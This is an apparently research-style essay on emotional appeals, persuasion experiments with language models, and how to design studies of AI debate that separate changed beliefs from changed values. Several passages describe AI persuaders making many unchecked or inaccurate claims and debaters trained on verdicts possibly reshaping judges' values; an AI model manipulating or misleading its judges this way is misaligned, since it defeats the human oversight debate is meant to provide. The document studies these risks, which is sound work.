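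In *The Place of Emotion in Argument* (1992), Douglas Walton defends appeals to pity and fear as legitimate but weak arguments. They can support a conclusion when people must decide with incomplete evidence, but a good objection should override them. They become fallacious when the emotion is irrelevant to the issue or when a speaker uses it to hide a lack of evidence.

The opposing view is that emotions can interfere with the rest of our thinking. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook argued that emotionally aroused people take in a narrower range of information. Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich (2004) found something similar when they asked people how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. People offered more for four when dots represented the pandas, but about the same for either number when cute pictures did. A judge moved by a photograph of the junction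 might likewise respond the same way whether closing the road would save one life or four.

Both views can be true of the same emotion. A driver may be right to fear an oncoming lorry, but that fear may still make her miss the child at the kerb.

### Fitting emotions

Philosophers call an emotion fitting if its object has the features the emotion presents it as having. Fear fits a dangerous junction, and envy fits a rival who has something good that we lack. The emotion's strength must also fit its object, so mild worry about a loose paving stone is fitting but terror isn't.

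In "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against confusing whether an emotion is fitting with whether it is morally right to feel it. The philosopher Yao, in a reply to them, explains that they regard the two questions as logically distinct. A review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a racist or sexist joke. We may have moral reasons not to be amused by the joke, but it could still be funny. The fallacy is to conclude that it can't be funny because being amused by it would be wrong.

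Similarly, an emotion can be justified and still be a poor reason for a decision. Suppose the driver who killed the cyclist was texting, and the judge is rightly furious with him. Her anger is a poor reason to close the road, because closing it would not punish him and would burden thousands of drivers who have done nothing wrong. She could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an emotion because she dislikes how a debater used it. Even if she thinks it was callous of the debater to use a mother's grief, it doesn't follow that the grief is excessive or that the junction is safe.

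### Four questions about an emotional appeal

If emotions are appraisals, they can be wrong in the same way as beliefs, so we should ask whether what the appeal leads the judge to believe is true. We should also ask whether the emotion is relevant to the choice, since an accurate emotion may concern something the decision won't affect, like the anger at the driver. And since whether an emotion is fitting depends on its strength, we should ask whether it is in proportion to what is at stake.

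An appeal could pass all three of these tests and still keep the judge from thinking about anything else. So we also need to ask whether it still sways her after she has had time to calm down and reconsider the rest of the case.

Suppose the mother's statement exists in two versions. In her own, she says that her son was nineteen, that a van turning across the junction hit him on his way to work, and that she still wakes at the time he used to leave. She says she doesn't know what closure would cost the shops, but she wants the judge to understand what one death in the figures means to a family.

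In the other version, the debater leaves out that the van was reversing out of a building site that has since closed. It quotes the son's last voicemail and describes his injuries at length. It says that another mother could get the same call any day, although he is the only person to have died there in twenty years. It ends by urging the judge to decide before she forgets him.

| | The mother's own version | The debater's version |
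|---|---|---|
| **Is it true?** | Yes. | Each detail about the son is, but "any day now" gives a false idea of the danger. |
| **Is it relevant?** | Yes, because closing the road would prevent collisions like this one. | Hardly, because the building site that caused the collision has gone. |
| **Is it in proportion?** | It presents one death as one death. | It presents one death in twenty years as a daily threat. |
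| **Does its effect survive a pause?** | Probably, if the judge has learned something from it. | Probably not, which may be why the debater wants a quick decision. |

The weighted sum shows how both versions could win. The judge again starts at −0.8, with a believed safety gain of +4. Suppose the mother's own version makes her realise that she had been treating a death as little more than a number, and she raises the gain to +6. Her leaning becomes

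L = (0.5 × 6) + (0.3 × −6) + (0.2 × −5) = 3.0 − 1.8 − 1.0 = +0.2

and she votes to close the road. Now suppose instead that the debater's version leaves the gain at +4 but halves her attention to livelihoods and freedom. Her leaning is then

L = (2.0 − 0.9 − 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.15 + 0.1) = +0.8

so the worse appeal wins by more. A week later, with all three values in view, the judge who heard the mother's own version is still at +0.2, while the one who heard the debater's version is back at −0.8.

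Proportion is the hardest of the four to assess, because there is no scale for how strongly a judge should feel about one death. Any safety gain above +5.6 would have been enough to close the road, and reasonable people could put the gain above or below that figure. Comparing cases can help. If the judge feels far more strongly about this death than about an equally likely one on the street beside the school, at least one of those feelings is out of proportion.

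### One victim or many

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, studied this kind of mismatch by paying participants $5 to complete a survey and then inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some first read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. In one of the experiments, people who read about Rokia gave $2.38 on average, those who read the statistics gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Learning that millions of others were in need seems to have made people less generous towards Rokia.

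The higher donations might have been a response to information in Rokia's story that the statistics lack. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, had already tested this by removing the personal details. In a laboratory game, participants were more willing to compensate people who lost money when those people had already been picked than when they were about to be picked. Participants knew nothing about the losers in either case, so the extra sympathy couldn't have been a response to anything about them. On the appraisal view, it is hard to see how that extra sympathy could be fitting.

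But later studies have found little or no effect. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 earlier results and found a very small average effect, a correlation of about 0.05. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated the 2007 research and found no support for the effect. They estimated that the type of victim explained none of the variation in responses, with an upper limit of 0.3%, according to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

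Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a different well-known experiment with 2,003 Americans in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. They found no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one. Researchers studying debate therefore shouldn't assume that one named cyclist will sway a judge more than a table of injuries. A long statement from a grieving mother still might, since it contains much more than a name.

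Small and colleagues also taught some participants about the mismatch before asking for donations. These participants gave less to the identified victim but no more to the statistical ones, so the lesson made them less generous overall. The failed replication makes this result uncertain too. If it is right, it is a problem for the test of whether an appeal survives a pause. A judge who cares less about the cyclist after a week of reflection may have corrected an excessive feeling, or she may just care less about everyone. To tell these apart, researchers could have her reread the mother's statement after the pause, next to an equally full account of the people closure would harm.

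### How American courts limit emotional evidence

Courts have long had to decide which emotional evidence a jury may hear. Under Rule 403 of the United States Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, among other things, "substantially" outweighs its value as proof. This standard favours admitting evidence, since a danger equal to that value isn't enough to exclude it. The UNC School of Government's *Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time [Rule 403]*, a guide to North Carolina's version of the rule, defines unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest deciding on an improper basis, "such as anger, sympathy, or fear".

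In this wording, emotion is mainly a threat to judgment. But under the drafters' notes, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 403*, judges should also consider whether an instruction to the jury would solve the problem and whether the party could prove its point in another way. The second consideration decided *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). Johnny Lynn Old Chief was on trial on charges that included having a gun despite a previous felony conviction. He offered to admit to the conviction so that the jury wouldn't hear that it was for a violent assault. The prosecution refused, and the trial judge let it present the details. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the judge was wrong to allow this, because Old Chief's admission proved everything the law required about the earlier conviction and the details added only prejudice.

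The Court also said that prosecutors may normally present the full story of a crime instead of accepting a bare admission. Justice Souter wrote that "a syllogism is not a story", and that jurors may need the details to see why a guilty verdict would be right. In a debate, we could ask whether a plainer statement would give the judge the same reason. If the debater only needs to establish that a cyclist died at the junction, one sentence is enough and the voicemail adds only distress. But a statistic can't replace the mother's account when the debater wants to show what a death does to a family.

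*Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) concerned testimony much like hers. Pervis Payne had murdered a woman and her two-year-old daughter and badly wounded her three-year-old son. When the jury was deciding whether to sentence Payne to death, the boy's grandmother testified that the boy cried for his mother and sister. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the Constitution allows such evidence, and overruled two of its recent decisions. Chief Justice Rehnquist argued that the harm a crime causes is relevant to its seriousness. He added that because a defendant may present almost any sympathetic evidence about himself, jurors who heard nothing about the victims would get an unbalanced picture.

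Justice Stevens replied in dissent that the family's grief had no bearing on Payne's guilt or blameworthiness and could only encourage jurors to decide by "their emotions rather than their reason". He also objected that evidence about a victim's qualities invites jurors to treat some victims as worthier of protection than others.

The two justices disagreed mainly about relevance. Stevens has a good case if a sentence should depend only on what the defendant deserves, since Payne may have known nothing about the people who would grieve. But the judge in the road debate is deciding how much risk people will face in future, not punishing anyone, and what a death does to a family is part of that risk. Stevens's worry about worthier victims still applies, because a cyclist with an eloquent mother may count for more with the judge than one who had no family to speak for him.

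Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the kind of emotion matters. In 2017, Narina Nuñez and colleagues reported that an angry statement from a victim's family made mock jurors more likely to choose the death penalty, while a sad statement did not. If the statements had only informed jurors about the harm, sad ones should have had about the same effect as angry ones. David Bright and Jane Goodman-Delahunty (2006) found that mock jurors in a murder case convicted more often when the evidence included photographs, whether gruesome or neutral, so horror can't be the whole explanation. But those who saw gruesome photographs felt angrier at the defendant, and this anger partly explained the photographs' influence.

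Judges often let a jury hear emotional evidence but tell it to use the evidence only for a proper purpose. Pace University's *Emotional Influence in the Courtroom* argues that these instructions don't work. If so, asking a debate judge to set aside the voicemail after she has read it probably wouldn't help much either.

### Emotion and information in AI persuasion

Several large experiments have compared emotional appeals by AI systems with appeals to facts, though with a single persuader and no opponent. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models discussed political issues with 76,977 British adults. Each model received one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or give facts and evidence. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.34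 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10.60 points for the instruction to give facts and evidence.

None of the other instructions beat the basic one by more than 1.37 points, so storytelling was less effective than information. Moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction. A debater that argues from the judge's own moral values may therefore gain less than the earlier research on reframing suggests.

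Human persuaders did not benefit from stories either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers and champion debaters. The human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

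Unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive a persuader was better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people suspected it of making things up. In the 2025 experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to give information reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The persuasiveness of factual claims therefore doesn't show that people are mostly persuaded by good reasons. A judge who gives in to dozens of claims she can't check hasn't weighed the reasons any better than one who gives in to a voicemail, so the four questions are as useful for factual claims as for emotional appeals.

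Facts can also stir emotions. In the 2026 research, an AI system instructed to explain concretely what donations achieve raised far more money for Save the Children than the canvassers did. People also rated it as more emotionally moving, although they may have rated it highly on everything because it had convinced them. This fits the appraisal view, because learning that a small gift would feed a hungry child gives someone a reason to be moved.

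The effects of information on opinion don't reliably last through a pause either. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People may forget good arguments as well as bad ones over that period, so a test of whether the judge's view lasts should use a shorter pause or let her reread the arguments.

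Emotion may matter more when people have to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions after talking to an AI system. In the second of two experiments, the researchers compared eight strategies. One aimed to arouse empathy and moral outrage through vivid imagery, and another supplied facts about the issue. Every strategy increased signing, by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. Supplying facts had the smallest effect on signing, although it was among the best strategies for changing opinions. The emotional strategy had a larger effect on signing but wasn't among the top three, so its effect was at most 20.6 points.

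A debate verdict seems closer to an opinion than to a signature on a petition, which would favour the debater with more facts. But the AI systems in this research increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition. A judge may be in a similar position if she already thinks closure is right but hesitates to impose it on the shopkeepers. An emotional appeal could then get her to act on her view.

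If the judge is an AI model, the results may differ again. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people in an online forum whose members confirm when a reply has changed their view. The models gave less weight than people to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. A debater that trains against such a judge might learn to sound authoritative instead of describing grief. This would be no improvement if describing grief was appropriate and the debater had nothing to support its authoritative tone. Emotional appeals can still sway models, however. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who used them when arguing with a model changed its response 40% of the time.

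### A developer's rule on emotional appeals

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It allows Claude to appeal to people's emotions "in ways that are accurate and relevant", and rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. These conditions match the questions about truth and relevance. It also tells Claude not to create false impressions through selective emphasis, a rule that would cover the debater's talk of another death "any day now". It has no test for whether an effect survives a pause, but it asks Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions through their own reasoning.

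It is unclear how much of this would apply to a debater. Anthropic's honesty rules for Claude, including the rule against manipulation, cover only sincere assertions. Writing a persuasive essay on request doesn't break them, because both sides know that the essay may not express Claude's own view. A speech for an assigned side in a debate seems similar, so Claude's broader principles about avoiding harm might be the only restraint on it. The exception makes sense for lying, since a judge who knows that a debater was assigned its side won't assume it believes what it says, but the voicemail can still upset her.

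## Telling changed beliefs from changed values in experiments

A judge who changes her verdict to closing the riverside road may have learned something about the shops, come to care more about safety, or both. The difference matters because evidence can correct a false belief but may do nothing about a changed value. We can't tell from her verdict whether her beliefs or her values changed. Most persuasion experiments have the same problem, because they record whether people changed their minds but not why.

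### Two changes and one verdict

Suppose the debater for closure convinces the judge that most customers come on foot, so she revises the harm to livelihoods from −6 to −2. It also leaves her with lasting weights of 0.65 for safety, 0.2 for livelihoods and 0.15 for freedom. In the weighted sum, her leaning becomes

L = (0.65 × 4) + (0.2 × −2) + (0.15 × −5) = 2.6 − 0.4 − 0.75 = +1.45

which is 2.25 higher than the −0.8 she started with. The table gives her leaning for each combination of old and new beliefs and weights.

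| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Old belief about the shops** | −0.8 | +0.65 |
| **New belief about the shops** | +0.4 | +1.45 |

If we change her belief first, the new belief accounts for 1.2 of the 2.25, or just over half. If we change her weights first, her leaning is already +0.65 before her belief changes, and the new belief adds only 0.8, or about a third of the total. It adds less because good news about the shops matters less to someone who cares less about shopkeepers. Researchers could average the two figures and credit her belief with 1.0, but this is only a convention, since nothing about the judge makes one order correct.

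Her vote is even less informative, since either change alone would have reversed it. If the changes were smaller, reversing it might take both. Suppose she revises the harm to livelihoods only to −4 and her weights only to 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. The new belief alone gives −0.2 and the new weights alone give −0.32, but together they give +0.22. With only one of the changes, she would have kept the road open, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two was responsible.

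A more useful question is how the judge would vote in each cell of the table. A single debate shows at most two of these votes, the one she would cast at the start and the one she casts at the end. To fill in the other two, researchers have to change her beliefs while holding her values fixed, or the reverse.

### People who agreed when a program would not

Moore and colleagues tried something like this with MindGames, in which their computer program chose among three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect three things, such as a school's budget, its students' choice of meals and animal welfare.

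In the first experiment, persuaders tried to persuade the program, whose values were fixed. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, succeeded in 65% of games when it could see what the program knew and valued, but in only 6% when it had to find out. Humans succeeded in 22% of games when they could see this information and 29% when they had to find out. A persuader who revealed facts at random would succeed at most 7.5% of the time.

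In the second experiment, people replaced the program. Moore and colleagues told them what to like and dislike, and offered a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, people answered a short survey about their preferences and then played with their own values. For both experiments, the researchers worked out what the program would have chosen given the same starting values and information.

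| Target | Persuader | Games analysed | Persuader's success rate | Success rate if the program had been the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with assigned values | o3 | 78 | 58% | 9% |
| People with assigned values | Humans | 106 | 35% | 1% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 41 | 66% | 12% |
| People with their own values | Humans | 105 | 45% | 4% |

People with their own values chose o3's proposal far more often than the program would have. Moore and colleagues infer that the persuaders probably changed how much weight people gave to the different effects, not just what they knew. If so, a few minutes of conversation with an AI system can change what somebody values. But several other things could explain the gap.

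The gap was almost as large when people had assigned values. For o3 it was 49 percentage points with assigned values and 54 with people's own, and for human persuaders it was 34 and 41. People may have drifted from their assigned values too, but they had a financial reason to stick to them. The five-point difference for o3 is smaller than the margin of error on its 66% success rate alone, which with 41 games is about 15 points in either direction, even if we treat the games as independent.

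Ties account for part of the gap. When two proposals look equally good, the program keeps its earlier choice, whereas a person can switch to the persuader's proposal without doing any worse. In the role-play experiment, people and the program chose differently in 39% of games. In about half of those games, the two choices were equally good given the assigned values and the available information.

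Some targets may also have agreed with their persuader out of politeness, without changing their values. Their instructions were to listen to the other player to help them choose, and some were very agreeable. One person with a human persuader answered a series of claims in favour of faster AI development with little more than "yes".

The program also used only a small part of what o3 told people, namely whether a proposal would raise, lower or not affect one of the three listed things. In one role-play game, a person preferred a school menu with more options. o3 claimed that too much choice leads children to throw away up to a fifth of their food, which would cancel most of the savings, and the person came to support its proposal. Someone could accept that argument and still value choice as much as before. In a game about ocean energy, o3 described slow-turning turbines, a 2% royalty for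 coastal towns and a 20% gain in biodiversity. The program could not have taken any of these details into account.

Moore and colleagues cite one conversation in which o3 seemed to reframe the target's values by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. But this argument is about the effects of safety controls, so a person who believed it might support looser controls because they care about safety.

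Another difficulty is that the scores ignored how strongly people felt. People answered the survey on a five-point scale, but Moore and colleagues reduced each answer to liking, disliking or indifference. Suppose someone cares twice as much about ocean health as about coastal jobs, and a proposal would help the ocean but reduce jobs. The program scores the proposal as 1 − 1 = 0, the same as if it had no effect, but counting ocean health double gives 2 − 1 = +1. One target told o3 that ocean health was "the most important thing" to them. If o3 then argued from that priority, it was appealing to a weight the person already had but the scores left out, not creating a new one.

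Some evidence suggests that the scores missed a lot. The third experiment began with 422 games. Moore and colleagues excluded 52 unfinished games and another 224 in which the target's first choice, before any conversation, differed from the one their scores implied. The scores therefore predicted the first choice in 146 of 370 finished games, or 39%, compared with 33% for picking one of the three proposals at random. In the games with o3, they predicted only 41 of 166, or 25%.

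Leaving out the mismatches is reasonable if they came from people who weren't paying attention. But if the scores didn't capture what people cared about, some of the remaining matches probably occurred by chance, and the program's 12% success rate depends on values those people may not have held. When Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back, o3 still did better than human persuaders when both could see the target's answers. That supports the claim that o3 is persuasive, but it doesn't show that o3 changed anyone's values.

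Repeating the survey after each game would have been a more direct test, but Moore and colleagues describe only the survey before play. Their results show that people respond to much more than the facts included in a simple model of choice. This could be because their values changed, they gained extra information or they wished to be agreeable.

### Facts that changed beliefs but not attitudes

Other researchers have corrected a factual belief and then checked whether a related attitude changed too. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2020) reports two such experiments, run during the 2016 American presidential campaign. In the first, 1,203 people in one sample and 2,983 in another read a news article. Some read about Donald Trump's claims of rising crime, and others also read a correction based on official statistics.

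The correction weakened even Trump supporters' belief that crime had risen. In the smaller sample, their average answer fell from 4.17 to 3.31 on a five-point scale. It fell less, to 3.62, if the article also quoted Trump's campaign chairman rejecting the statistics. But the correction did not significantly change how favourably they rated Trump.

In the second experiment, people watched a televised debate between Trump and Hillary Clinton, and some then read a correction of what Trump had said about jobs leaving Michigan and Ohio. The correction made supporters of both candidates more accurate about unemployment in those states. Five days later, it had no detectable effect on their ratings of Trump or their intended votes, though his supporters who read it were slightly less likely to say he had won the debate.

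Immigration research shows a similar pattern. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments over 11 years. Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. In a summary for Good Authority, Sides writes that estimates in one experiment fell by six percentage points among people who read the correct figure, and by 11 among those who guessed before learning it. People's views on immigration did not consistently change.

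The few effects that appeared went in opposite directions. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016), an earlier version of the paper, describes experiments in which people were asked whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, on a scale where 5 means far fewer. In 2006, people who received a correction averaged 3.74, compared with 3.51 for those who only guessed. In 2008, people who read the correct figure averaged 3.53, compared with 3.83 for those who only guessed. Two experiments from 2010 showed no clear effect when combined.

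A fact can change a belief without changing a decision if the belief had little to do with the decision, so an unchanged decision doesn't show that political attitudes come from values and that facts hardly matter. If the judge learns that the detour is shorter than she thought and revises the harm to freedom from −5 to −4, her leaning rises by only 0.2. The number of immigrants may likewise matter little to someone who is worried about jobs. Sides notes that people in another study became more supportive when they received a broader set of facts, including how immigrants fare economically and whether they learn English.

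Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, corrected Americans' beliefs about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare and again found little effect on attitudes. In a longer version of the paper, they name one notable exception to this pattern. Haaland and Roth (2020) told people about evidence that immigration had not harmed local workers, a harm that many opponents of immigration say they care about.

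Experiments may also find no change for more ordinary reasons. Someone who strongly supports a candidate may like them slightly less and still vote for them, just as the judge would still keep the road open if her leaning rose from −3 to −2. In the larger sample used by Nyhan and colleagues, the crime correction might have lowered Trump's rating among his supporters by almost half a point on a five-point scale, and the researchers could not have distinguished that drop from chance. In the second experiment, they measured beliefs about unemployment on the night of the debate but attitudes to Trump five days later, when any effect might have faded.

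Support for a candidate or a policy is closer to a verdict, which depends on both beliefs and weights, so it is not itself a value in the sense used here. These studies show that a verdict can stay the same when one belief changes, but they don't show how much weight people gave to anything.

### What the large AI experiments recorded

The largest experiments on AI persuasion also measured verdicts of this kind. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) asked people how much they agreed with political statements before and after a conversation with a model. They covered 707 issues and contacted some people again a month later, when 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) measured people's views on the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants immediately after they talked to a chatbot.

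Someone who becomes more opposed to a higher minimum wage might now believe it would eliminate more jobs, or might now care less about low-paid workers than about small businesses. A rating of agreement would not distinguish between these changes, even if it were repeated a month later.

Telling changed beliefs from changed values also matters for training. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how much each reply would shift a person's opinion, then had it choose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies. This made open-source models more persuasive by 2.32 percentage points. A system that learns from shifts in opinion is rewarded as much for changing someone's values as for changing their beliefs, because its training data don't distinguish the two.

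In their 2026 experiments with petitions, Hackenburg and colleagues also recorded whether people signed. Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the effect on support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). How much people said they had learned was strongly correlated with the change in their support (r = 0.87) but not with signing (r = −0.15). This suggests that changed beliefs explain much of the change in support. But the correlations compare group averages, and people's sense that they learned something is weak evidence of which belief changed. A signature doesn't show that someone's values changed either, since a person who has always cared about child poverty may sign just because they were asked.

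Research on AI models has the same ambiguity. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* reports that GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its choices about what to do after debating another model about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. The paper uses "belief" for any position a model states or acts on, so the figures could reflect changes in what GPT-5 took to be true, in how it ranked moral principles, or in both.

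### Questions that can separate the two

Researchers could ask the judge directly how much she cares about safety before and after the debate. This is easy, but her answers may be hard to interpret. If she has just learned that the junction is more dangerous than she thought, she may call safety "more important" because more is at stake on this road. The change in her beliefs would then look like a change in her values. Asking her beforehand may also prompt her to form an opinion she didn't have before.

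A better approach is to have her choose between invented options whose effects the researchers specify. Suppose they describe a scheme in another town that would score +3 for safety and −6 for livelihoods, with no effect on freedom. With her old weights, her leaning is 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, so she rejects it. With her new weights, it is 1.95 − 1.2 = +0.75, so she accepts it. What she learned about customers on the riverside road doesn't affect her answer, as long as she accepts the effects as stated. Researchers can ask her about many such schemes and estimate the weights that best explain her choices. Market researchers use a similar method to learn how buyers trade price against quality.

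However, she may not accept the effects as stated. If the debate has convinced her that warnings about lost trade are always exaggerated, she may treat −6 as −3 and accept the scheme even though her weights have not changed. Researchers can reduce this problem by describing effects that have already happened, such as a shop closing, instead of forecasting effects. They can also ask her afterwards what she thought the effects would be.

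Another option is to return to the riverside road and ask her whether she would still close it if the shops would lose as much trade as she first thought. If only her belief has changed, her leaning goes back to −0.8 and she says no. If her weights have changed, her leaning is +0.65 and she says yes, whether or not her belief has changed too.

Researchers would learn more by asking how bad the harm to the shops would have to be before the judge kept the road open. With her old weights, the answer is about −3.3, and with her new ones, about −9.3. Slovic's research suggests that people give different weights when they name a figure than when they choose, so researchers should compare answers to the same kind of question before and after the debate. People also find it hard to reason as if they had never learned something, so the judge's new belief may still influence her.

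A change in her values should also affect decisions that nobody mentioned in the debate. One test is a dispute about whether a factory should slow its machines to prevent injuries, at some cost to its workers' pay. Another road would be a worse test, since a judge who has learned that customers come on foot may assume the same about other shopping streets. If she now sides with safety in the factory more often than similar people who did not see the debate, her values have probably changed. If she doesn't, she may still care more about safety on roads, because a value can be narrower than a word like "safety" suggests.

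| What researchers ask after the debate | If only her belief changed | If only her weights changed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| How important is safety to you? | Same answer as before | Higher rating | She may mean safety on this road |
| Would you accept the invented scheme? | No (−0.3) | Yes (+0.75) | She may not accept the stated effects |
| Would you close the road if the shops lost as much as you first thought? | No (−0.8) | Yes (+0.65) | She may be unable to ignore what she learned |
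| Should the factory slow its machines? | Same answer as before | More likely to say yes | The new value may apply only to roads |
| Two weeks later, would you still close the road? | Yes (+0.4) | Yes (+0.65) | The answers don't separate the two |

As the last row shows, researchers cannot tell a changed belief from a changed value by waiting, since either can last or fade. They can use waiting to identify a temporary shift in attention. If the debate has pushed safety to 0.6 and livelihoods to 0.24 only while she decides, she would accept the invented scheme that day, with a leaning of +0.36, and reject it two weeks later. Researchers therefore need to ask about invented schemes twice.

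### When values shape beliefs

All these questions assume the judge's beliefs and values can change independently, but people often believe what suits their values. Suppose a debater says nothing about the shops and only persuades her to give safety more weight. She now wants to close the road but would feel bad about ruining the shopkeepers, so she tells herself they will manage. If she revises the harm from −6 to −2, she ends up at +1.45, as if the debater had shown her the customer figures. A researcher who measured her beliefs and weights afterwards would attribute part of her new verdict to information she never received.

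Hopkins and colleagues suggest that something similar explains their results. People may overestimate the number of immigrants because they dislike immigration, in which case correcting the estimate would not change the dislike. Rovelo and colleagues mention motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts" in their subtitle. The judge could do this by accepting the new figure for the shops and then deciding that closure would improve safety less than she had thought. Lowering the safety gain from +4 to +1.6 would return her leaning to −0.8.

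The effect has limits. The Trump supporters who read the crime correction gave more accurate answers even though the facts were unwelcome. But in the smaller sample, they rated the accuracy of federal crime statistics at 2.7 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.0 among supporters who read Trump's claim uncorrected. They seem to have accepted the figure while becoming more suspicious of its source. Nyhan and colleagues also expected people to explain falling crime in ways that suited their politics, such as crediting tougher policing, but found no evidence of this.

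Researchers can detect this spillover by randomly varying what the debaters say. If people who hear only an argument about values become more optimistic about the shops, their values have affected their beliefs. Likewise, learning about the collisions may make people care more about safety. Random assignment shows the overall effect of each argument, but it alone can't show whether the judge changed her vote because her beliefs changed or because her values did, so researchers still need the invented schemes and the questions about different facts.

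### A design for a debate study

A study of AI debate could combine these methods. The researchers would invent a town with a road like the riverside one, so that judges have no knowledge of it beyond what they read. They would then prepare four versions of the same debate and assign each judge to one at random:

- Neither addition: both sides discuss the collisions, the shops and the detour.
- New fact: the debater for closure also shows that most customers come on foot.
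- Value argument: it argues instead that nobody should have to accept danger for someone else's convenience.
- Both additions.

All four versions would be the same length, and the opponent would have the same room to reply. Half the judges would finish with the opponent's closing statement, and the other half with the statement from the debater who favors closure. Before the study, people who don't know its purpose would check that the value argument contains no new facts about the road and that the statement of the new fact doesn't praise safety.

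A week before the debate, half the judges would choose between a dozen pairs of invented schemes. Researchers could then compare the two halves to see whether answering these questions affects how people respond to the debate. Straight after the debate, all the judges would give a verdict, rate how strongly they favour it, and estimate the injuries, lost trade and delays. They would also choose between new pairs of schemes and say how much trade the shops would have to lose before the judges would keep the road open. These answers would be anonymous, to reduce the pressure to agree with anyone.

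Because people may not act on their stated opinions, each judge would also divide a small donation of real money between a road-safety charity and a fund for struggling shops. Two weeks later, the judges would see a list of all the relevant values, choose between more schemes and decide the factory dispute.

If the judges resemble the one in the weighted sum, their average leanings would be −0.8, +0.4, +0.65 and +1.45 for the four versions. The researchers should report all four instead of claiming that beliefs caused a certain percentage of the change. They should also decide in advance what counts as a change in values. One reasonable rule is that the value argument must shift choices between invented schemes towards safety, and the shift must last two weeks. A similar shift in the factory dispute would show that the new value extends beyond roads. If the judges' votes change but their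 estimates and choices between schemes don't, the researchers should record the cause as unknown.

The study would need roughly 7,000 judges, assuming their leanings vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. About 100 judges per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the 1.2-point effect of the new fact. But the new fact adds only 0.8 points when the judges also hear the value argument, and detecting the 0.4-point difference between these two effects would take about 1,760 judges per version. A study of that size would be expensive but feasible, given that almost 77,000 people took part in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

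Experiments with prepared speeches can measure the effect of each kind of argument, but not which kind a trained debater would use. A fifth group should therefore judge live debates between systems trained to win verdicts. These judges should have access to the same facts as the other groups and answer the same questions afterwards. If their choices between schemes shift as much as those of people who heard the value argument, and the shift lasts, the debaters have probably changed the judges' values. If only the judges' estimates change, the researchers can compare those estimates with the facts of the invented town to see whether the debaters informed or misled them.

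With an AI judge, researchers could give each version of the debate to a fresh copy of the same model, so differences between people would not obscure the results. They could also remove one argument from a transcript and run the judgment again. But the two-week delay would be meaningless for a model whose parameters stay fixed. Researchers would instead ask the judge about the factory dispute while the debate transcript is still in its context, then ask a fresh copy that had never read the transcript. Different answers would show that the debate affects the model's choices on other questions while it can still read the transcript.

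## What debate rules can do about each failure

A barrister can defend her partisan speeches by pointing to the rules of the trial, and a debater needs rules that could support the same defence. The people who run a debate decide who judges it, what the judge hears, when she votes and how her vote becomes a reward. One rule already in place gives each debater an opponent. Experiments suggest that this helps people who arrive with mistaken beliefs, but the experiments tested questions of fact. We still rely mostly on reasoning from examples to tell whether this or any other rule would protect a judge's values.

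### Judges who arrive with a view

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports the largest of these experiments, with 507 participants. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In each condition, about half the participants began with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. In the main condition, each person chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

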